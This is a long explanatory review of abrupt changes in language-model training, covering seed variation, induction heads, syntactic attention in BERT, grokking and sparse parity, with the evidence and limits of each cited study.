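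Runs with similar average scores can still differ on single questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two Pythia models of the same size gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For most of training the value was only about 0.5. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five runs per size. Early in training the runs became less alike for a while, even though each kept getting better at predicting text. Runs of the larger models later became more alike again, but runs of the smallest model ended about as different from one another as they had started. The differences were greatest for rare words. This measure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the runs form clusters.

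*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for splits in the same Pythia runs by tracking one question at a time. In one task, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The step at which they learned it varied widely between seeds, though larger models usually learned it earlier. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two saved copies of the model 1,000 steps apart (0.7% of training). Because the score is a probability, an all-or-nothing metric can't be the cause of the jump.

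The same model also learned different examples of one task at different times. A benchmark that averages over hundreds of questions would smooth out these leaps, which may be why the PolyPythias scores look so stable. The tasks are elementary, though, and every model has fewer than a billion parameters. Also, not every ability arrives at a random time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that one kind of attention head, which helps a model continue repeated text, formed after nearly the same number of training steps with each of three seeds.

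Results for larger models show little variation, but they come from few runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. If one run in five failed to learn some skill, all three runs would still succeed about half the time. Even after ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

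The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained are the best evidence at a larger size. Across 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was never much above 2 percentage points. If half the runs had scored 20 points higher than the other half on some benchmark, the standard deviation there would have been 10. But these runs saw the training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They also stopped while their scores on standard MMLU were still at chance, so they could not have split into successes and failures on it. The 13-billion-parameter model whose MMLU score later jumped was a single run.

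## The drop in training loss when induction heads form

General training loss did not reveal which copies of a Qwen model would succeed on MMLU and which would fail. Early in training, however, a language model learns a skill that improves its predictions of so many tokens that the average loss itself drops. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked this drop to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence.

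### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies information from it.

If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token. After a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, another "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens.

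The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies the identity of each token into the next position. B's position then contains the information that A came before it. When A occurs again, the induction head uses this information to attend to B's position and copies B.

An ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier head to supply this information. The key at B's position depends only on B, so no head can search for the token that came after A. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, a single layer could get around this only by being exponentially wider.

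Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact rule, which prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. A simple rule for the induction head prevented about 65% of the corresponding increase, or about 75% when the rule could also match two tokens in a row. The account is nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

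### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run each. Some had one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by subtracting the average loss on the 500th token of a passage from the average loss on the 50th.

This score stayed below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss computed with natural logarithms. A score of 0.15 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is about 1.16 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. At 0.4, it is about 1.5 times as high.

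Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had what Olsson and colleagues call a bump. A loss curve normally falls more and more slowly, but here it fell more steeply for a while before flattening again, without rising. They found this nowhere else in training, and the one-layer models had no bump.

A change must affect many tokens to be visible in the average loss. If a model learns a skill that raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 100%, but only on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by just 0.0005 nats. Copying is useful far more often. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.7% of the tokens in its training text complete a pair already seen in the same context. Lowering the loss on each of those tokens by 0.5 nats would lower the average loss by 0.16 nats.

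The change is also visible in the losses on single tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect both results from a model that has started to copy.

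All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the bump, since the loss and the in-context score are both continuous in the model's probabilities. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* reports that in a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, the attention pattern and the rank of the correct token changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy, a harsher metric that counts the correct token only if it is the model's first choice, rose slightly later.

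### Do the heads cause the drop?

The bump in the loss curve and the formation of induction heads happen in the same window, so they may have a common cause, such as a change in the training settings. Olsson and colleagues report no scheduled change that matches the window. In their small models, though, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the bump came between about 1 and 3 billion. The one-layer models followed the same schedule without a bump, so the schedule can't be the whole cause, but it may have affected the timing.

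The missing bump in one-layer models fits the theory, since they can't form ordinary induction heads. But they differ from deeper models in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In their "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes

s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where kⱼ is the ordinary key at that position and each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. The key at B's position can now include information about A without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models went through the sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before.

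The researchers also removed single attention heads from trained models and measured the in-context score again. In small models without MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately), induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. The score is a difference between two losses, so a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction can gain more from context.

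These experiments make a strong case in small attention-only models. The case is weaker in models that also have MLP layers, because removing a head can disturb a later MLP layer that has little to do with copying. For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments and only about 15 snapshots each. Each snapshot came after at least twice as many training tokens as the one before, so only about one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is too few to show how abrupt the change was within that window. The small models had 200 snapshots, about 50 million tokens apart, which give much better evidence of a sharp change.

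Olsson and colleagues also suggest that models may at this point gain a general ability to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that appear together. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) defines a single early transition by both induction heads and other specialised heads, whose attention follows grammatical links.

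Şahin and colleagues later provided causal evidence in a larger model. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way, and another with the loss excluding the 31.7% of tokens that copying could predict. Learning to copy could do little to reduce the second model's loss, and the sudden change disappeared. After 5,000 steps, the second model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, also reached 94%, so training on fewer tokens didn't explain the difference. The ordinary model's in-context score rose suddenly when computed over all tokens, but not when computed only over tokens that it couldn't have copied. This supports the view that copying produces the jump in the score.

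### The same score at every size

After the change, the in-context score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts text better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so its losses on the 50th and 500th tokens are lower by about the same amount.

The jump therefore appears over training time but not across model sizes, except for a step between one layer and two. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this step may explain an earlier finding that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling law as deeper ones.

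In-context learning can still change later in training while the score stays constant. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so the model has to reduce the loss by the same 0.4 nats from a lower starting point. That reduction is probably harder to achieve, and mechanisms other than induction heads may contribute to it. Olsson and colleagues couldn't explain why the added difficulty and the model's improvement should balance so closely.

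### Why smooth learning can produce a sudden drop

The change may be sudden because the circuit's two heads depend on each other. A previous-token head does little to predict repeated text unless a later head uses its output, and the later head has nothing to match until the earlier one works. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in two-layer transformers without MLP layers.

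In one experiment, a network was trained on images of handwritten characters. Each example contained two images with labels, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random from one example to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the example, but it then stayed at 50% accuracy and a loss of about 0.69. Eventually the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

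To find out which parts caused the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the network's computations at their correct outputs from the start of training and let it learn the rest. They call this clamping. It led them to divide the circuit into three parts:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches the new image to the earlier one.
- The induction head copies the label to the output.

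When the network had to learn only to copy the label, its loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. The loss also fell almost smoothly when the network had to learn only the matching. When the network was given just the first-layer part and had to learn the other two, the loss still showed a plateau and a sudden drop, although the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, the quantities are three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1:

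loss = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a at the rate (1 − abc)·bc. If b and c are both 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because improving a barely reduces the loss while b and c are small. As b and c grow, a improves faster, which in turn speeds up b and c. The table shows the loss when a starts at 0.1 and b and c either also start at 0.1 or are already correct.

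| Training time | Loss when all three must be learned | Loss when only a must be learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.00002 |
| 8 | 0.40 | almost 0 |
| 9 | 0.17 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

In the middle column, most of the improvement comes in the last fifth of the time, even though all three numbers grow continuously and nothing about the training changes. A sudden drop in loss therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the learning process.

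The division into parts also helps explain when the drop occurs. When Singh and colleagues added more image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't. When they added more labels, copying took longer but matching didn't. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

Their networks also had redundant heads. The strongest induction head could solve the task alone with about 98% accuracy, and so could the remaining heads without it. Removing one head at a time can therefore make every head look unimportant, which is a reason for caution about removal experiments.

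This explanation comes from a task in which a model can only get beyond 50% by matching and copying. A language model can learn many other things from text, which is probably why its loss keeps falling before the bump. Similar plateaus appear in other small tasks.

### Copying and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much earlier text helps a model predict later text. The term usually means few-shot learning, in which a model performs a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and a model could do well on either measure without doing well on the other.

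"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports induction heads with more abstract behaviour in the largest model it studied. One head attended to the corresponding words in another language. Another placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples that followed the same template, such as a colour followed by a fruit. These are a few selected heads, so they show what induction heads can do but not how much large models rely on them.

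A rival explanation involves function vectors, which are compact representations of a task. Researchers can extract one from certain attention heads and add it to the model's computation to make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the heads that contribute most to these vectors don't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

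*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads reduced it too, but when the researchers spared those that also ranked among the top function vector heads, the effect in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as removing random heads. On Olsson's score, removing induction heads mostly had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

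In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared abruptly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, whereas function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models need the simpler induction mechanism to learn the more complex one. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, but it kept improving gradually long afterwards.

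The experiment by Şahin and colleagues weakens this stepping-stone idea. They tested their models on 34 tasks whose answers call for more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other examples. The ordinary model averaged 20.6%, and the model with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5%. In some prompts, the correct answer had already appeared as the answer to another example. With those prompts excluded, the model with little incentive to copy did better, averaging 22.1% compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

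So models can learn this kind of few-shot task without the sudden change. But the training method didn't remove induction-like attention entirely, because one head still reached a high matching score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Weak induction heads might be enough to help a model learn the task. Accuracy was also low in both models, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

More of Olsson's proposal would hold under a broader definition of induction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts, working in parallel with heads that copy single tokens. Models relied on the concept-copying heads to translate words and on the token-copying heads to copy nonsense. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly.

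Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences after seeing labelled examples. About ninety heads match the new sentence to examples of the same class and copy their labels. Gao and Gao call them "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". This result doesn't contradict the finding that other heads matter more when the model must produce a new answer, because in this task the answer is always in the prompt. Match-and-copy mechanisms seem important in large models, but there is little evidence that all of them appear in the early jump.

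### When the change happens in other models

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't universal. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

tokens before induction heads emerge ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each training update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size had no detectable effect. For Pythia's settings (B = 1,024 and C = 2,048), the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. It marks the point where the strongest head begins to improve, so it should give an earlier date than a test for fully formed heads.

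The formula works less well for Olsson's small models. Each update contained about a million tokens in sequences of 8,192, for which the formula predicts that the change begins at about 0.4 billion tokens, but it began at around 1 billion. The formula was fitted to shorter sequences and ignores the learning rate, whose slow rise may account for some of the delay.

A small difference in the training text can determine whether induction heads form at all. In one experiment on artificial text, 10% of tokens were repeats of an earlier token. Induction heads formed when the repeat was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened 20% of the time.

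In more recent open models, the first public snapshots often come too late to show induction heads starting to form. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found a set of induction heads in OLMo 1B at 23 billion tokens and in OLMoE at 20 billion, the earliest snapshot available. Both points are within the first 1% of training. The heads in the circuit later change, and only about a third of all the heads in either the early or the final set were in both.

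Xu also tracked heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text, whatever it contains. In OLMo 1B, their share jumped from 7% to 70% of all heads between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, long after induction heads had formed. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, the share rose gradually.

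## The drop in training loss when a masked language model learns syntax

Masked language models, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, show a similar drop in loss early in training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) linked this drop to attention heads that begin to track grammar, much as Olsson and colleagues had linked an earlier case to induction heads. Chen and colleagues then added a training penalty that kept the grammar-tracking heads from forming. Models trained with the penalty throughout ended up worse at grammar, but models that had it only briefly did slightly better for a while.

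### Measuring grammar inside and outside the model

Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used masked language model with 12 layers, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Training hides 15% of the tokens in each 512-token passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The loss covers only the hidden tokens.

Linguists often describe the grammar of a sentence as a set of links between words. In "The old dog chased a ball", "old" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "ball" depend on "chased". Every word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word, its parent. Earlier researchers had noticed that some of BERT's attention heads connect words with their parents, so that one head may link adjectives to nouns and another objects to verbs. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

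To measure it, they used every attention head to predict each word's parent. A head's prediction is the other word with the highest attention weight to or from the given word. For each type of link, they picked the head that predicted best. The share of words whose parents these heads predicted correctly is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). Part of the score requires no knowledge of grammar, because the parent of an adjective such as "old" is often the next word.

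The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a correct sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and one with an error, such as "These patients do respect himself". A masked model doesn't directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so they hid one token at a time and added up the log-probabilities the model assigned to the hidden tokens. The model gets a point if the correct sentence has the higher total, and guessing would score 50%.

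### Two jumps during one drop

In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At 256 passages per step, this is after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with 13 million tokens, which should be 13 billion.) The UAS jumped as the steep drop began and then levelled off, but the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise rapidly during the second part of the drop. By step 100,000 the loss was 1.77 and BLiMP accuracy was 74%. Over the next 200,000 steps the loss fell to 1.55, while BLiMP accuracy rose by only one point.

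Chen and colleagues date a jump in a score f to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the change just after t minus the change just before it. If accuracy is 55%, 56% and 64% at three equally spaced steps, the value at the middle one is 8 − 1 = 7 points. Even a very smooth curve has a step where this value is largest, so the formula can date a jump but can't show that there was one. For that, one has to look at the curves.

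The scoring is unlikely to have created the jumps, since the loss is continuous. The researchers also replaced the UAS with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), where p and q are the model's probabilities for the correct and incorrect sentence. Both scores still jumped. But the BLiMP replacement is a weak test, because the ratio is close to 0 or 1 when the log-probabilities differ by several units. It is 0.73 for a difference of 1 and 0.99 for a difference of 5.

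The jumps in the scores probably weren't caused by the model's parameters moving faster during this period. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, well before the drop, and the jumps remained when the researchers plotted the scores against the distance the parameters had travelled instead of the number of steps.

The evidence for the order of the two jumps comes from these three runs. Five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models, also have snapshots from during training, but these are too far apart to show which score rose first, since both had already risen by step 20,000.

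### A penalty on grammatical attention

The jump in structure could come before the jump in ability without causing it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the quantity that training minimises to

prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words in the passage. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives from word i to word j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative λ rewards it. In the runs with temporary suppression, λ was 0.001. Since no attention weight exceeds 1, the penalty for a passage with 500 links could then be at most 500 × 2 × 0.001 = 1, which is large compared with a loss of 1.77.

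The table shows averages over three seeds. The losses don't include the penalty or reward.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

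When the researchers suppressed the structure throughout training, neither the UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump, and BLiMP accuracy stayed well below normal. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had about the same loss as the ordinary model after 100,000, but its BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. The promoted model had by far the highest loss but normal BLiMP accuracy. So grammatical ability depended more on the structure than on how well the model predicted text overall. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the suppressed model's BLiMP accuracy of 62% has a standard error of 5 points.

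The structure seems necessary for the normal level of grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong, because the suppressed model still did better than guessing and, as they acknowledge, eventually learned other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than grammar. Linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages the model from using nearby words in general, and the suppressed model did pay less attention to nearby words. None of the runs penalised attention between unlinked words that were equally close, which would have separated the two effects. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely related to the structure, but they point out that BLiMP accuracy still jumped after the structure appeared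 when they changed its timing.

### What the model learns instead

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, much earlier than the drop in ordinary training. At about this time, the model got better at predicting a hidden word within a long stretch of text, and then within shorter ones. The researchers think the model was learning to use the general content of a long passage instead of the words grammatically linked to the hidden one. Since it learned this strategy sooner when it couldn't use syntactic attention, they argue that the two strategies compete.

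The runs with temporary suppression support this. When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the UAS jumped earlier and by more than in ordinary training. The loss at step 100,000 was also lower, but only by 0.02, which means the typical probability of the correct token was 2% higher. Luck may have contributed, because the researchers chose 3,000 steps for having the lowest loss of the durations they tried. The advantage was gone by step 300,000.

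Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in UAS until there was no clear jump. Models did worst on every measure when the researchers removed the penalty around step 6,000, while the model was learning the other strategy. Removing it later did less damage, so the harm can't come only from having less time to train without the penalty.

The promoted model is weaker evidence of competition. Its loss was about 0.6 higher than normal, but the reward may have raised the loss by keeping attention heads focused on linked words when other words would have been more useful. That could happen even if the two strategies don't compete in ordinary training.

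### Grammar or word order

*DecBERT* (2022) gives a different explanation of the steep part of BERT's loss curve. The researchers compared a BERT model that receives the position of each token with one that does not. At first the two had almost the same loss, which suggests that both treated a passage as an unordered collection of words. Then the loss of the model with positions fell steeply, while the other model's loss began to level off. With attention masks that make word order easier to learn, the plateau before the drop lasted 3,000 steps instead of about 7,000.

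The two explanations are compatible, because a head can hardly find a word's grammatical parent without some information about word order. But word order also helps a model predict words in many other ways, so syntactic heads may account for only part of the drop. A sudden drop alone doesn't show how much these heads contributed. For example, *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports a sudden drop in a Dutch BERT model's loss between its 16th and 20th passes through the training text, but doesn't link it to grammar.

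### More seeds and less data

Chen and colleagues' three runs and the five MultiBERTs runs with snapshots all acquired the structure. These eight successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and some seeds learn the wrong rule on question formation. Chen and colleagues also warn that a better architecture or better training settings might make the jumps disappear.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, tested some of this with a smaller, four-layer BERT model. The UAS again rose abruptly as the loss dropped, at all four learning rates they tried, but this depended on the amount of training text. The structure appeared with 60,000 passages of 128 tokens, while models with much smaller training sets overfitted early and showed no such drop. The main experiment used five seeds, and results varied most between seeds near the amount of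 text at which the structure began to appear. They didn't measure BLiMP accuracy, so the experiment confirms the link between structure and loss but not the later rise in ability.

They also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. In one version, a head starts with a tiny alignment m₀ to a useful feature of the data, and early in training the alignment grows as

m(τ) = m₀ · e^(Cτ),

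where τ is training time and C measures how sharply the loss curves downwards at the starting point. With m₀ = 0.001 and C = 1, the alignment is still only 0.02 at time 3 but reaches 0.4 at time 6. Growth at a constant rate can therefore look like a plateau followed by a jump. In a limiting case, a larger C also reduces the amount of data needed for the head to specialise, in the same proportion as it reduces the time.

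### The same sequence in other models

The closest replication is in models that predict the next token. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* reports that in Pythia models the UAS jumped at around 0.5 billion training tokens, and BLiMP accuracy then rose sharply. In GPT-2 models with one or two layers, BLiMP accuracy was already rising before the UAS jumped at around 32 to 64 million tokens. It stopped rising during the jump and then rose again.

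The researchers also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with Chen's penalty. At λ = 0.001 the UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and at λ = 0.01 it hardly rose. The penalty lowered BLiMP accuracy, and the stronger penalty lowered it more. The effect of suppression is therefore not limited to masked models, although these networks are very small.

Some of the early rise in BLiMP accuracy may come from familiar phrases. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and divided BLiMP pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five of the six types of grammar that met their criteria, accuracy reached 80% sooner for pairs whose key phrase had appeared. A model can therefore start getting good scores before it applies a rule to new phrases,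 which might explain why the GPT-2 models improved on BLiMP before their UAS jumped.

In fully trained models, the connection between structure and ability is much weaker. Across the 25 MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. They report R² values of −317 and −2,821, which an ordinary straight-line fit can't produce, so the scatter plots are better evidence. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise reports that tests for syntax inside a model don't explain its BLiMP accuracy. Because these comparisons only test whether having more of the structure helps, they don't show whether a model can learn grammar without any.

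Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed". On a scale where 1 means that the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means that it treats "bed" as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The effect was significantly larger than that of intervening on random heads on only one of two measures. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information is available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. Some heads still matter in finished models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening three heads in Pythia 1B improved its accuracy on related BLiMP tasks, or left it unchanged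 where it was already near the maximum.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked one grammatical skill, subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia 1B and ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter model. The models learned agreement early, at first using many neurons spread across the network. The attention heads involved often changed after the skill was stable. In Pythia 1B, two heads controlled agreement early in training and a different one did later. So the order seen in BERT, where specialised heads form before the ability appears, may not hold for every grammatical skill or every kind of model.

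## Small algorithmic tasks where the loss stalls and then falls

Learning is easier to follow in a small network trained on a single task with a known solution than in a language model, where researchers looking for induction heads or grammar must pick out one skill from the thousands the model is learning. On many such small tasks, the loss stays flat for much of training and then falls quickly, while other continuous quantities inside the network change gradually from early on.

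### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 95 + 4 = 2. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the training equations. In the best-known run, it was trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It got almost all of these right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half was still close to chance after 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly 1,000,000 to get almost all of those right. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking.

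The delay also appears in the loss. The training loss fell early, while the test loss, measured on equations left out of training, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. It is less clear how sudden the change was, because the usual plot has a logarithmic time axis. Steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 make up nine-tenths of the run, so the improvement could look slow on a linear axis.

The delay depends on the training set-up. On a related task with permutations, networks trained on 25–30% of the equations took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. With much more data, the training and test curves moved together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed grokking from algorithmic tasks and produced it on image and language tasks.

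### Adding numbers by rotating around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what changes before the test loss falls by working out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's parameters.

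The finished network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, it scores every possible answer c with terms of the form

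cos(w(a + b − c)),

which equal 1 if c is the correct sum and are smaller otherwise.

A single frequency separates some answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, just one less than 113. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions in the network that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from a uniform guess.

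Knowing the algorithm allowed them to define two new losses:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the five frequencies in the output. It is low if the network can already add with the trigonometric method.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. It is low if the network can answer them from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
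|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses hardly moved while the network shifted from memorisation to the trigonometric method. The test loss fell only when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Suppose, for example, that on an unseen pair the trigonometric method puts the log-probability of the correct answer 10 units above every other answer, but memorisation adds m units to one wrong answer. The loss is 5.0 if m = 15, 0.7 if m = 10 and 0.01 if m = 5, even though the method has not improved.

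One internal measure, which tracks how few frequencies the network's weights rely on, did rise sharply during cleanup. The role of weight decay is unsettled. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off in their best-known run. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay, so memorisation can't be the only cause of sudden drops.

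Test loss can also fall sharply without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a method that fits the training data exactly, gives more weight to the input features that matter most to the fit, and repeats, so the training loss was zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, the test loss stayed flat for the first eight rounds, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer, and then fell sharply. Meanwhile, the feature weights moved gradually towards a striped pattern suited to modular arithmetic.

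### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a row of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. Suppose n = 5 and the label is the product of the second and fourth numbers. The input (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1) then has the label (−1) × (−1) = +1. Flipping a single number changes the label only if it is the second or fourth. A network that has found only one of these two positions still does no better than guessing.

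In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network can solve this task. They used new random examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise. In most architectures, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

The gradient shows how a network can make progress while its loss is flat. Take one artificial neuron that adds up the five inputs in the example and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss rewards outputs that agree with the label. The push on the weight for input xᵢ is then the average of

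label × xᵢ if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.

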